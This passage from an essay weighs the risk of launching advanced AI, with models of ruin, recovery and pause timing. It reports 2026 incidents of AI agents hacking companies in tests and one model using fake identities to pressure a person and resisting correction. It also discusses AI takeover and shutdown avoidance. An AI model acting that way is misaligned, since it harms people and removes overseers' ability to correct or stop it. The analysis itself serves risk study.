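Thorstad also doubts that the risk will fall far enough. If today's technology is dangerous because of its power, later technology could be more dangerous still. Some writers hope that humanity will become wiser or more united, but he thinks this would reduce the risk too little. For example, if a country with 5 percent of the world's people acted for all of humanity, its reasons for preventing extinction would become at most twenty times as strong, but the pessimist needs a much larger fall in risk.

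He sets aside the argument that advanced AI could end the dangerous period, because it raises too many other questions to settle in one paper. This version of the hypothesis matters most for decisions about AI, and his objections to the other versions don't refute it.

### Whether faster growth shortens the dangerous period

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that stagnation carries risk, though economists often treat it as perfectly safe. If existing technology is already dangerous, faster progress can reduce the total risk by bringing solutions sooner. Suppose humanity must pass through a stage of development that carries a 0.2 percent risk of extinction each year. The total risk is 18 percent if the stage lasts 100 years, but 9.5 percent if progress is twice as fast and the stage lasts 50. If progress stops during this stage, the yearly risk continues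 and extinction eventually becomes almost certain.

Progress can also make people more willing to pay for safety, since extra consumption matters less to them as they get richer. In the 2024 version of the paper, the yearly risk is proportional to

A^α x^β,

where A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that society keeps instead of giving up for safety. Better technology raises the risk if x stays the same. But the model assumes that β is larger than α, so a society can always become safer by holding its consumption steady as technology improves. If α is 1 and β is 2, doubling A and halving x leaves consumption unchanged and halves the risk. With sufficiently curved utility, the best policy lets risk rise at first and then lowers it so quickly that humanity may survive indefinitely.

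This version answers Thorstad's objection that an earlier draft by Aschenbrenner treated consumption, rather than technology, as the source of danger. His other objections still apply. Safety research can create dangers of its own. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also direct them towards it. Governments may also spend too little on safety because most of the benefit goes to other countries and later generations. The model excludes the first problem by assuming that β exceeds α, and the second by assuming that policy is optimal.

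Even if both assumptions hold, the argument is stronger for faster progress in general than for faster AI development. Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish the risk of remaining at a dangerous level of technology from the risk of developing something new. In slides for a January 2025 talk, their example of the second is building an AI "with unknown but immediate impact". Building such an AI sooner doesn't make it safer. They acknowledge in the latest version of their paper, as quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post, that merely bringing risky experiments forward "leaves cumulative risk unchanged". If running many experiments at once is disproportionately dangerous, faster growth raises the risk from developing new technology.

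They still conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may be high, because any danger from existing technology is a reason not to stop growing. The blog's lesson, that people should outrun risk instead of waiting, is too simple for a technology whose main danger comes from its launch.

The basic model also assumes that everything speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety policies improve on a fixed schedule while other technology accelerates. In their example, humanity has some chance of surviving forever at the original speed but none at the higher speed. A race to build AI could resemble this if the research needed to control the systems can't keep up.

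### When the safer future is worse

A long future does not by itself justify Bostrom's rule if some surviving futures are much better than others. *Against Maxipok* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) argues that the rule depends on Dichotomy, the assumption that possible futures cluster at two extremes of value. If Dichotomy is false, the safest policy may not maximize expected value.

In an example from the same essay, the world's governments could form a strong world government that reduces the risk of extinction from 1 percent to zero. It would also make authoritarian control permanent, which would lower the value of all future civilization by 5 percent. If the future without it is worth 100, the choice is:

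| Option | Chance of survival | Value if humanity survives | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the present system | 99% | 100 | 99 |
| Form the world government | 100% | 95 | 95 |

Someone who minimizes ruin chooses the world government, even though the present system has the higher expected value. Eliminating a 1 percent risk of extinction is worth giving up at most 1 percent of the future's value, while eliminating a 50 percent risk is worth giving up as much as half. Minimizing ruin therefore approximates maximizing expected value well when extinction is likely, but poorly when the risk is already small.

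A defender of maxipok could reply that a bad enough government is an existential catastrophe, because Bostrom's definition includes permanent and drastic losses of potential. This reply covers a dictatorship that destroys nearly all the future's value, but the rule then needs a threshold for what counts as drastic. If the threshold is half the value, a future that is 49 percent worse counts as an OK outcome, while one that is 51 percent worse counts the same as extinction.

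William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse broadened this criticism in *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series. They argue that a civilization could be rich, peaceful and free and still lose most of its potential value through a serious moral mistake. Suppose humanity has a 90 percent chance of survival, but its future if it survives would be only half as good as the best it could achieve. If the best future is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, the expected value is 45. Guaranteeing survival would raise it to 50, while making the surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 90.

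These figures compare the size of the two problems, not how easy they are to solve. People with different values can agree that extinction would be terrible, but they disagree about which future would be best. An attempt to improve the future could also entrench a mistake. If people would tend to agree on better values after enough reflection, survival might be most of what they need to reach a good future.

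Improvements may also fade, whereas extinction is permanent. If a reform makes the first thousand years of a billion-year future 50 percent better and has no further effect, it adds only 0.00005 percent to the total value. MacAskill and Assadi reply that some early choices could last, including the values people build into advanced AI and the design of the first global institutions. Few human institutions have lasted even a thousand years, so their reply depends heavily on AI making such choices last in a way that earlier technology did not.

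### A large future with or without AI

A large future can make an expected-value maximizer either very cautious or very reckless about AI, depending on whether humanity can reach it some other way. Suppose the large future is so valuable that only the chance of reaching it matters. Let q be the chance of reaching it without launching now, and s the chance of reaching it if humanity launches now and avoids ruin. Launching gives a chance of (1 − δ)s, so the break-even risk is

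δ* = 1 − q/s.

| Chance of the large future without launching now (q) | Break-even risk if s is 100% | Break-even risk if s is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | Never launch |
| 50% | 50% | 17% |
| 10% | 90% | 83% |
| 1% | 99% | 98% |

In the first row, the large future is available with or without the launch. If background risk is the only obstacle and a successful launch would remove it, the break-even risk again equals the background risk. Bostrom's argument about delay applies here because q includes the chance of launching AI later. Waiting ten years gives up one part in 100 million of a billion-year future. If waiting creates no other danger, it is worthwhile whenever it reduces the risk from AI by more than one in 100 million.

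In the last row, the large future is very unlikely without AI. This could be because people would never settle other stars without it, or because only AI could end the time of perils. In Thorstad's model, suppose AI permanently lowers extinction risk from 20 percent to 2 percent per century. The expected value of the future then rises from 4v to 49v, and the break-even risk is 92 percent. Someone who minimizes the risk of ruin over the next century would launch only if δ were below about 18 percent. Over ten centuries, they would accept a δ of up to about 87 percent.

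Whether the choice is now or never therefore matters a great deal. Someone who thinks humanity could wait fifty years and then build AI more safely has a high q, even if they believe that AI is essential to a great future. The last row applies only to someone who thinks that refusing this launch would probably rule out the large future for good, perhaps because civilization would collapse first or a temporary ban would become permanent.

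Bostrom's own rule, maxipok, does little to prevent a large gamble in that situation. His definition of existential catastrophe is broad enough that it could include a future in which humanity lived comfortably on Earth for a million years but never spread further. If q is 1 percent and s is 100 percent, maxipok recommends a launch with a 90 percent chance of killing everyone, because the alternative carries a 99 percent chance of existential catastrophe. Someone who minimizes only the risk of extinction would usually refuse to launch.

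## Whether the catastrophe is final

Bostrom's definition can put extinction and a comfortable life confined to Earth in the same category, even though people who stayed on Earth might later change course. Anyone who follows a rule against ruin has to decide which disasters allow recovery, while someone who maximizes expected value can give each kind of disaster its own value.

Let w be the share of the value of a successful launch that remains after a failed one. The value of a failed launch, R in the earlier formula, is then wV₁, and the break-even risk becomes

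δ* = (1 − V₀/V₁)/(1 − w).

Here δ is the chance of any failed launch, including one that people recover from. If not launching is worth 90 percent as much as success, the break-even risk depends on w as follows:

| Value left after a failed launch (w) | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| −1 (as far below extinction as success is above it) | 5% |
| 0 (equal to extinction) | 10% |
| 0.25 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
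| 0.8 | 50% |
| 0.9 (equal to not launching) | 100% |

Disagreements about w matter most when w is high. Raising w from 0 to 0.1 adds about one percentage point to the break-even risk, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 50 points.

Two different dangers can have the same w. Suppose that half of all failures of one launch would kill everyone and the other half would do no lasting damage, so that w averages 0.5. Suppose that every failure of a second launch would permanently halve the value of the future. Someone maximizing expected value treats the two launches the same, but someone minimizing the risk of ruin does not. If each launch has a 10 percent chance of failure, the first carries a 5 percent risk of ruin, while the second carries a risk of 10 percent or zero, depending on whether a permanently worse world counts as ruin.

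### From extinction to recoverable accidents

Extinction is the clearest case of a final catastrophe, because nobody is left to rebuild. The main argument against its finality is that something else could take humanity's place. Parfit says Earth will stay habitable for a billion more years, which leaves time for another intelligent species to evolve. AI systems that outlived humanity might also have valuable lives of their own. On an impersonal view, either possibility could raise w above zero, but neither would help anyone alive today.

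Permanent loss of control to AI is harder to identify. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that a United Nations scientific panel defined loss of control in September 2026 as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. This definition includes temporary losses, even one that lasts an afternoon. At a conference in November, Stuart Russell asked, "How do we retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves?" A system that was better than people at planning could foresee their attempts to switch it off and prevent them. But today's AI systems depend on power stations, chip factories and repair crews that people run. This is a good reason to expect recovery now, but it will become weaker if robots take over that work.

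Russell's question also applies to launches that succeed. If people have to keep control forever, a one-time δ leaves out the risk of losing it later. A 0.1 percent chance of losing control each year after a successful launch amounts to a 9.5 percent chance over a century.

A lasting dictatorship would leave people alive but unable to change how they are governed. Past dictatorships have ended when the ruler died, when soldiers refused orders or when another country won a war. AI could remove all three weaknesses. It could enforce a ruler's wishes after his death and replace the soldiers who might disobey, and a regime that controlled the whole world would have no foreign enemies. The LessWrong post *Here Are The Pathways* argues that almost any future totalitarian regime would use state-of-the-art AI to seize control. The post describes the danger of AI-enabled coups as convincing but notes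 that little empirical work exists on it.

Keeping power forever is much harder than seizing it. One claim in a series of essays on why this could be the most important century in history is that AI could keep societies stable for billions of years. *Weak point in “most important century”*, by the same writer, lists this claim among the series' weakest points and calls the main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". A permanent regime would need AI that stayed loyal through countless copies and upgrades, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. But a dictatorship can be final for the people living under it without lasting forever. If it had a 1 percent chance of falling each year, it would last a century on average, a small part of a million-year future, but it would have a 67 percent chance of outlasting someone with 40 years to live.

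A collapse of civilization could kill most people and still leave enough to rebuild. If 99 percent of today's 8 billion people died, 80 million would remain, many times the number alive when farming began. Growing at 1 percent a year, they would reach 8 billion again in about 460 years. Europe recovered from the Black Death, which killed perhaps a third or more of its people in the fourteenth century. That is encouraging but limited evidence, because the plague left a far larger share of people alive, and they still had their farms and tools. People rebuilding today would also have to do without much of the most accessible coal and oil, which earlier generations have used up. After a collapse caused by AI, they might still face the original danger as well, such as hostile systems still running or an engineered disease still spreading.

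Society can usually survive large accidents, such as an AI system shutting down a power grid. Any deaths are final, but survivors can repair the damage and change the rules. Worse outcomes are more likely if the accident can spread. Taleb and colleagues give the 2008 financial crisis as an example. Banks had come to depend on one another during decades of apparent stability, which hid how easily one failure could cause others. An AI accident could similarly spread through shared software, or it could start a war. But the world economy recovered from 2008, so a disaster can spread widely without being final.

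Whose welfare counts can matter as much as how the disaster unfolds. Suppose a failed launch kills 90 percent of people, and the survivors take a thousand years to rebuild a civilization that then lasts a million years. On a person-affecting view, w is at most about 0.1, while on an impersonal view it is about 0.999, because the collapse removes only a thousandth of the future. If both sides put V₀/V₁ at 0.9, the person-affecting maximizer accepts a risk of up to 11 percent, while the impersonal maximizer would launch even if the collapse were certain.

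The impersonal view usually supports more caution about extinction, but here it justifies taking very high risks. It justifies less risk if recovery is uncertain. With an 80 percent chance of recovery, w falls to about 0.8 and the break-even risk falls to about 50 percent.

### The value of a world run by AI

If AI systems took control and spread through the universe, the value of that future would depend on what they did. The AI researcher Paul Christiano guessed that a future run by an unaligned AI, meaning one that isn't trying to do what humans want, would recover about 25 percent of the expected value lost by failing to build an aligned one. He was very unsure, and thought further reflection could lower the figure to zero or raise it above 90 percent. With V₀/V₁ at 0.9, the break-even risk is 10 percent if w is zero, but launching is justified at any risk if w is above 0.9.

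Christiano calls an AI a "good successor" if he would rather hand it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10 percent chance of extinction and otherwise an aligned AI. For a maximizer who values extinction at zero, the handover must then be worth more than 90 percent as much as an aligned AI (w > 0.9). Someone who minimizes ruin could accept the handover only if they saw the AI as continuing humanity's story. If ruin means that humans can never regain power, the handover makes it certain, while the gamble carries a 10 percent risk.

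Christiano's argument for good successors begins with the golden rule. People help strangers who can offer nothing in return because they would want the same help if their positions were reversed. He thinks similar reasoning could apply to aliens, which an unaligned AI might resemble. He would find the argument extremely compelling if the AI came from the same range of possible civilizations as humanity. He imagines simulating evolution until a civilization appears and then giving it control, but admits this is an implausible way to build AI. Companies instead train AI to do useful work, so the argument applies much less strongly to the systems they are likely to produce.

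He also gives reasons for pessimism. People who expect to be happy with whatever AI does often think of it as humanity's child, but he finds it just as accurate to compare AI to a corporation. An automated company could spread through the universe pursuing some distorted version of profit. He separates the question of whether an AI deserves kindness from the question of whether it would do anything good with the universe. Someone can believe that an AI can suffer and still not want it to rule. Companies could make people more likely to confuse these questions by training AI systems to seem sympathetic.

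*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that low estimates of w often come from a stereotype of unaligned AI as either a "paperclip maximizer", a hypothetical AI that wants only to make paperclips, or a system with random goals. The essay bases this claim partly on a Twitter poll, which is weak evidence of why people hold their views and no evidence that those views are wrong. A better reason to expect more from unaligned AI is that companies train today's systems on vast amounts of human writing, so their goals may resemble human ones. However, human goals have included conquest and slavery, so this resemblance would not guarantee a good future.

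A world run by AI could also be worse than extinction. Pain helps animals learn what to avoid, and evolution's reliance on it suggests it may be an efficient way to guide behavior. An AI that didn't care about suffering might therefore create huge numbers of workers that could feel pain. How likely this is depends on what kinds of systems can suffer, which nobody knows. Even a small chance could make the average w negative if the suffering were great enough.

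If w is 0.25, an AI takeover can look better than never building advanced AI. Suppose humanity would never settle other stars without AI, so that V₀/V₁ is only 0.1. The takeover is then worth two and a half times as much as not launching, and a maximizer would launch however likely failure was. Christiano does not draw this conclusion. He thinks aligned AI is by far the most likely way to reach a good future, and he treats an unaligned successor as a backup plan. An aligned AI would also leave people free to keep thinking before making an irreversible choice.

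### When every option can end in ruin

Deciding against a launch can also lead to an irreversible outcome, since other dangers could still cause extinction. Bostrom expects the risk of existential catastrophe without superintelligence to rise as other powerful technologies appear.

A ban on advanced AI could be a final catastrophe if it permanently prevented a much better future. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, though Bostrom notes that they seem to want superintelligence eventually. Governments can repeal a treaty that has no end date, so a ban would become permanent only if something prevented them from ever changing it.

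Suppose launching now has a 90 percent chance of success and waiting raises this to 96 percent, but waiting could also turn into a permanent ban. If success is worth 1, extinction 0 and the future under a permanent ban 0.5, someone maximizing expected value should wait if the chance of the ban becoming permanent is below about 13 percent. If the future under the ban is worth 0.9, waiting is at least as good as launching now, however likely the ban is to last. Someone minimizing the risk of extinction would wait in both cases. These comparisons leave out dangers from other causes during the wait.

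That danger can reverse the advice of someone who minimizes ruin. Suppose a launch carries a 10 percent risk of ruin, and success cuts the yearly background risk from 0.2 percent to 0.02 percent. Over n years, the total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9998ⁿ with a launch and 1 − 0.998ⁿ without one:

| Period | Total risk with a launch | Total risk without a launch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10.2% | 2.0% |
| 50 years | 10.9% | 9.5% |
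| 100 years | 11.8% | 18.1% |
| 1,000 years | 26.3% | 86.5% |

If every background catastrophe is final, someone who minimizes ruin should launch only if they look more than about 58 years ahead. If humanity would recover from half of them, the yearly risk of ruin falls from 0.2 to 0.1 percent without a launch and from 0.02 to 0.01 percent after a successful one. The launch then lowers the total risk only over periods longer than about 117 years. If humanity would instead recover from half of failed launches but from no background catastrophes, the launch lowers the total risk over periods longer than about 28 years. People who agree on how often disasters happen can therefore reach different decisions because they disagree on how often humanity would recover.

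The assumed background risk is also high compared with Toby Ord's estimates, which imply about 7 percent per century from causes other than AI. If a successful launch cut that risk by 90 percent, a launch with a 10 percent risk would lower total risk only over periods longer than about 160 years. If background risk rises, as Bostrom expects, that period would be shorter.

A maximizer who counts all future years equally gets a much clearer answer from the original figures. If the yearly risks never change, humanity can expect to last 500 years without a launch. A successful launch raises this to 5,000 years, or 4,500 after allowing for the 10 percent risk of failure. The break-even launch risk is 90 percent if the only choice is between launching now and never launching. Someone who could wait 20 years and then launch with a 5 percent risk would do better to wait, because the launch risk would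 fall by five percentage points while the wait would add only about 4 percent of background risk.

Launching and not launching both carry a non-negligible risk of ruin, so a ruin ban gives no guidance if it applies to every option. Taleb and colleagues recommend avoiding actions that can lead to ruin, or changing the options so that none can, but neither is possible in this example. A defender of the ban could still oppose the launch by arguing that imposing a danger is morally worse than leaving one in place, but not launching would leave humanity with an 18.1 percent risk of ruin over a century instead of 11.8 percent.

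### The AI incidents of 2026

AI systems broke out of their intended limits many times in 2026, and the companies recovered. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity test. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the breach was serious but had limited immediate consequences. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists other incidents with limited damage. Google's Gemini hacked three companies in another test, and an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, but the tip was marked as spam.

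The Korea Times editorial *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) argues that the year's "rogue" AI incidents resulted mainly from oversight and engineering flaws that known security practices can reduce. This explanation is reasonable and gives companies useful things to fix. But people can fix a flaw after an accident only if they are still in control. Booth also points out that similar behavior in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. Society would probably have recovered even from that, so the possibility of a larger accident is not in itself evidence that AI could cause a final one.

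Recovery from the incidents also didn't depend on quick detection. The attack on Hugging Face ended on July 13, but OpenAI didn't detect suspicious activity on its own systems until July 19, according to Hindustan Times. OpenAI described the agents' actions as a byproduct of trying to solve the test. A system that was trying to keep power could have used those six days to copy itself or hide.

Taleb and colleagues reject the argument that a danger can be ignored because it has not yet caused ruin. The number of recent incidents helps show why. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organization that tracks reported cases, counted about 340 loss-of-control incidents in the 30 days ending August 7, or 11.3 a day. If one incident in 10,000 led to ruin, humanity would have had a 97 percent chance of surviving those 30 days, but a full year at that rate would carry a 34 percent chance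 of ruin. The calculation shows how little a month without disaster can reveal about rare disasters. It is not a forecast, since most reported incidents are probably far too minor to carry any such risk.

Recoverable incidents can still improve estimates of how often AI systems escape control and how well safeguards work. They should change someone's estimate of the chance of ruin only if they provide evidence about failures that people couldn't reverse. Suppose someone thinks a launch has a 5 percent chance of ending in extinction, and after the incidents they conclude that it also has a 10 percent chance of causing an accident that society would survive. Their estimate of the chance of ruin is still 5 percent. Someone maximizing expected value would value the launch less because of the possible accident, whose harm could be large but would be much smaller than that of extinction.

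The behavior of Anthropic's Mythos 5 is more relevant to whether a catastrophe would be final. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, it created fake identities to pressure a person into approving malware. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic found it "very difficult" to turn the model away from the attack, even after telling it that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people. The company says its newer models are less likely to behave this way. Resistance to correction makes recovery harder, but it would make a loss of control permanent only if the system could also stop people from shutting it down.

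## Pausing and pacing development

If a failed launch might be irreversible, the natural precaution is to wait until AI is safer, but other dangers and ordinary deaths continue during the wait. The best length for a pause depends on how quickly safety research lowers the risk of a launch and how much harm each year of delay does.

### When to stop waiting

Write δ(t) for the chance that a launch t years from now ends in ruin. Until the launch, humanity faces a background risk of β per year, which a successful launch would remove. Humanity survives until year t with probability e^(−βt), and the launch then succeeds with probability 1 − δ(t). The overall chance of coming through is therefore

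e^(−βt) × (1 − δ(t)).

Another year of waiting lowers the first factor and raises the second. The two effects balance when

−δ′(t)/(1 − δ(t)) = β,

where −δ′(t) is the speed at which the launch risk is falling. As long as the left side is larger than β, waiting improves humanity's chances. Once it drops to β, further delay makes them worse. In his review of earlier work, Bostrom puts the condition in words: the best moment comes when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard.

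Suppose the launch risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, and the background risk of extinction is 0.05 percent a year. A planner who counts future generations and wants humanity to reach a long future waits about 36 years, until the launch risk is just under 0.5 percent. Someone minimizing the total probability of ruin does the same. A planner with a 1 percent risk ceiling launches after 28 years. But a planner who maximizes the life-years of people alive today launches after about eight months, at a risk of 18.6 percent, if life expectancy is 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, as Bostrom assumes.

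The large gap is between the two planners who maximize expected value. Replacing the impersonal planner's rule with the ceiling shortens the wait by seven years and lowers humanity's chance of success only from 97.8 to 97.6 percent. Launching after eight months lowers that chance to 81 percent. But most people alive today would not survive the long wait. Bostrom's figures imply that 2.5 percent of those still living would die each year without superintelligence, so almost 60 percent would be dead after 36 years.

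The size of the gap depends on how fast safety research makes progress. These are the best waiting times when the launch risk starts at 20 percent:

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Counting future generations | 1% risk ceiling | Counting only people alive today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 143 years | 298 years | Launch at once |
| 10% | 36 years | 28 years | 8 months |
| 50% | 8 years | 4.3 years | 2.6 years |
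| 90% | 3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |

If research cuts the risk by 90 percent a year, all three planners launch within about three years despite their moral differences. Those differences affect their decisions far more if research cuts the risk by only 1 percent a year.

Fixed ceilings also have a weakness when progress is slow. In the first row, the planner with the ceiling waits 298 years, during which other dangers have a 14 percent chance of ending humanity. A planner concerned only with humanity's survival would launch after 143 years and accept a launch risk of 4.7 percent.

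### How long people alive today should wait

Bostrom works out the last column in the simplest of his timing models. With m₀ and m₁ again as the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and a as the rate at which the launch risk falls, life expectancy is highest if the launch takes place when the risk has come down to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + a).

If safety research makes no progress, a is zero and the formula gives the same 97 percent break-even risk as his simpler model. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, a is about 0.105 and the threshold is 18.6 percent. Delay isn't worthwhile when the initial risk is below the threshold, so at that rate of progress, the planner immediately launches a system with an initial risk of 5 percent.

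Slower progress in reducing risk doesn't always mean a longer wait. With an initial risk of 80 percent, the planner launches immediately if the risk falls by 0.1 percent a year, because waiting would barely reduce it. The planner waits about 14 years if the risk falls by 1 or 10 percent a year, less than 5 years if it falls by 50 percent, and about a year if it falls by 99 percent.

Changing how the planner values life-years has a moderate effect. In the case with a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, a 3 percent discount rate lengthens the wait from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the planner doesn't wait at all, and adding some risk aversion makes the wait 1.1 years. All of these waits are far shorter than the 28 years needed to meet the ceiling.

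### Before or after AGI exists

A year of safety research may be worth more at some stages than at others. Bostrom therefore divides the wait into the periods before and after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term he deliberately does not define precisely. Researchers can study only weaker systems until AGI is available, when they can study the AGI itself and use its abilities to help with their work.

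In one of his scenarios, research before AGI lowers the launch risk by 5 percent a year. Once AGI exists, the yearly rate rises to 70 percent for 3.6 months, then drops to 25 percent for a year, 5 percent for five years, and 2 percent after that. The first 3.6 months remove about 30 percent of the risk, as much as seven years of research before AGI. A short pause after AGI exists can therefore reduce the risk more than a much longer pause before it.

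If AGI is already available under this schedule, the best pause is 3.6 months at an initial risk of 5 percent, 1.3 years at 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years at 80 percent. Each pause ends exactly when the assumed progress slows down, so these lengths mainly reflect Bostrom's inputs. If AGI is ten years away and the planner can choose how fast to develop it, at a 20 percent risk they would skip all ten years and pause for 1.3 years at the end.

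This advice works only if developers can safely study a powerful system before they launch it. Bostrom's multiphase model leaves out danger from the system itself during the pause. But the attack on Hugging Face began in a test, so AI can do harm while its developers are still examining it. Bostrom considers a world that becomes more dangerous for other reasons as AGI approaches, such as weaker AI helping people make biological weapons. If that danger doubles the yearly death rate, the best pause at a 20 percent risk shortens from 1.3 years to 6.6 months.

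### Waiting for information

So far, delay has been useful because it makes the system safer. It can also reveal how dangerous the system already is.

Suppose a successful launch is worth 100, never launching is worth 80, and ruin is worth 0. A new system is equally likely to carry a 2 percent or a 30 percent risk of ruin. Launching it now has an expected value of 84, which is better than never launching. If a year of testing would reveal the true risk, the planner could launch the system if the risk is 2 percent and shelve it if the risk is 30 percent, for an expected value of 89. Testing is therefore worth the wait if a year's delay reduces the expected value by less than 5.

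Economists call this gain option value, because waiting keeps both options open. The gain exists only if the test could change the decision. If the worse risk were 15 percent, the planner would launch whatever the result, so waiting a year would gain nothing. The gain also depends on the launch being irreversible. If people could withdraw a dangerous system before it did lasting harm, they could launch it at once and learn from experience.

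Information can also lead the two rules to the same decision. An expected-value maximizer who couldn't wait for the test would launch this system, while someone with a 5 percent risk ceiling would refuse because the average risk is 16 percent. After a perfect test, both would launch the system if its risk turned out to be 2 percent and reject it if the risk turned out to be 30 percent.

Because real tests are imperfect, Bostrom also models a planner who initially treats seven levels of risk, from 1 to 99 percent, as equally likely and runs an imperfect test each time research has cut the risk by another 20 percent. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait before launch from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent, because the planner stops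 delaying systems that keep passing. Expected value rises in every scenario, but by at most 3.6 percent. Bostrom attributes the small gains partly to his assumption that tests are infrequent and insensitive. The gains also disappear if a company intends to launch regardless of the test results.

Option value supports a policy that changes with the evidence rather than a fixed launch date. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) reports a related finding by Koh and Sanguanmoo that a speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee if it adapts as people learn about a technology's dangers. Gan also cites work by Acemoglu and Lensman and by Gans on adopting a technology while society is still learning about its harms.

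### A monthly ceiling on risk

Regulators could also limit the danger directly and let companies decide how to stay within the limit. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, proposes this in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) as the last and most demanding of four options. The simplest is a temporary pause in which companies use all their computing power to serve customers. Another would require companies to spend at least 70 percent of their computing power on customers and 25 percent on safety research that they publish. A third would let them use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research.

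Under the last option, independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the danger from each company's work. The government would then enforce a limit, for example 1 percent existential risk per company per month. Over 18 months, a company that always just met this limit would carry a total risk of

1 − 0.99^18 ≈ 16.5%.

With three such companies and independent risks, the total risk would be about 42 percent. If the slowdown stretched development to 30 months, the same monthly limit would allow a total risk of about 60 percent. A monthly limit on risk therefore doesn't guarantee that a slower transition is safer overall.

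The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its 1 percent threshold is "enormously high". It compares the threshold with the US aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight-hours. The threshold allows each company about 11 million times the yearly risk that Stuart Russell proposed.

The limit is so high because it is based on what the project thinks the United States could achieve alone. In the project's worked example, development at full speed takes 18 months from the point where AI fully automates coding to the point where it outperforms top human experts at nearly everything, and carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Careful regulation lowers the chance to about 40 percent, and dividing that risk among three companies gives roughly 1 percent a month. The limit is a target for reducing the risk of ruin as far as the project considers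 practical, not a judgment that a 1 percent monthly risk is acceptable in itself.

Assessors would also have to distinguish a 0.5 percent monthly risk from a 2 percent one, for an event that has never happened. The project expects companies to press them for low estimates, and warns that a malicious government could use these subjective estimates to punish a company it disliked. Limits on computing power are easier to check, but the project thinks a fixed share would add most of the extra time while AI is still relatively weak. Extra time is more valuable later, when the danger is greater and AI can do more to help with safety.

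### Limiting both danger and delay

A ceiling on risk can require a very long pause if safety research is slow, and governments may not tolerate a pause that long. Gan asks when a regulator can promise both a monthly limit on risk and a deadline for development.

In his model, an AI company divides its computing power among customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. Some of the danger comes from running a powerful model at all, and it accumulates each month. The rest comes from each advance to a stronger model, however fast the advance. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that reduces both:

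monthly hazard = (danger of running the model + danger of advancing) × e^(−S).

Every increase of about 0.69 in S halves the hazard. Slowing down without learning anything leaves the danger of advancing unchanged and adds months of exposure to existing models. Gan calculates that if safety research achieved nothing, limits on computing power would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and a rule requiring companies to use older models for research would raise it by 16.8 points.

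Gan takes most of his numbers from the AI Futures Project's example. Development takes 18 months at full speed and can take up to 12 months longer before a rival catches up. The limit on danger is about 1.6 percent per company per month. Without any safety knowledge, the most advanced model would be about 57 times as dangerous as this limit allows, so research has to halve the hazard almost six times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet both the danger limit and the 30-month deadline.

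He proposes that the company devote all its computing power to safety research for a year, then follow its original full-speed development schedule. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so the schedule then requires an eighth of it instead of half. The company uses the rest for safety and reaches every milestone exactly a year late.

The policy requires safety research to be at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent in Gan's full-speed scenario. Customers lose everything they would have received in the first two years, but this is only 13 percent of the value of five years of service because AI services become much more valuable later. If research is as productive as assumed, a version with 7.5 months of learning also leaves an 8 percent risk, and customers lose only 4.1 percent of the five-year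 value.

If these figures were right, an expected-value maximizer and someone minimizing the chance of ruin would both choose the policy over full speed, because it raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 25 to 92 percent with a modest loss of services. Someone who accepts at most a 1 percent total risk would still reject it, as would anyone who could lower the risk further by waiting longer.

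However, the large fall in risk is partly built into the model. Gan sets the productivity of safety research by assuming that a one-year pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent, which is his interpretation of the AI Futures Project's guess. He says the numbers are judgments, not estimates, and nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. The 75 percent starting risk is far above the 10 percent median in the latest survey of AI researchers. The result also depends on early safety knowledge remaining useful for stronger models. If half of it became obsolete, the policy would not work even with research as productive as Gan assumes.

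Gan's model also gives a reason to doubt that late pauses are best. Pausing for another month is worthwhile if the knowledge gained, multiplied by the hazard still ahead, exceeds the hazard during that month. In his 18-month scenario, this holds at the beginning but fails from about month 16, when the current AI system is already very dangerous and few risky advances remain. Even if safety research becomes three times as productive along the way, the best time to start a year-long pause is still the beginning. If half of early knowledge also becomes obsolete, the best time becomes month 9, but waiting until then lowers the chance of catastrophe by only three percentage points more than pausing immediately.

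Bostrom and Gan give different advice mainly because Gan counts the danger from a model that developers have built but not yet launched. Evidence about how well companies can contain such models would do more to settle the question than further argument about the value of the future.

### How pauses can backfire

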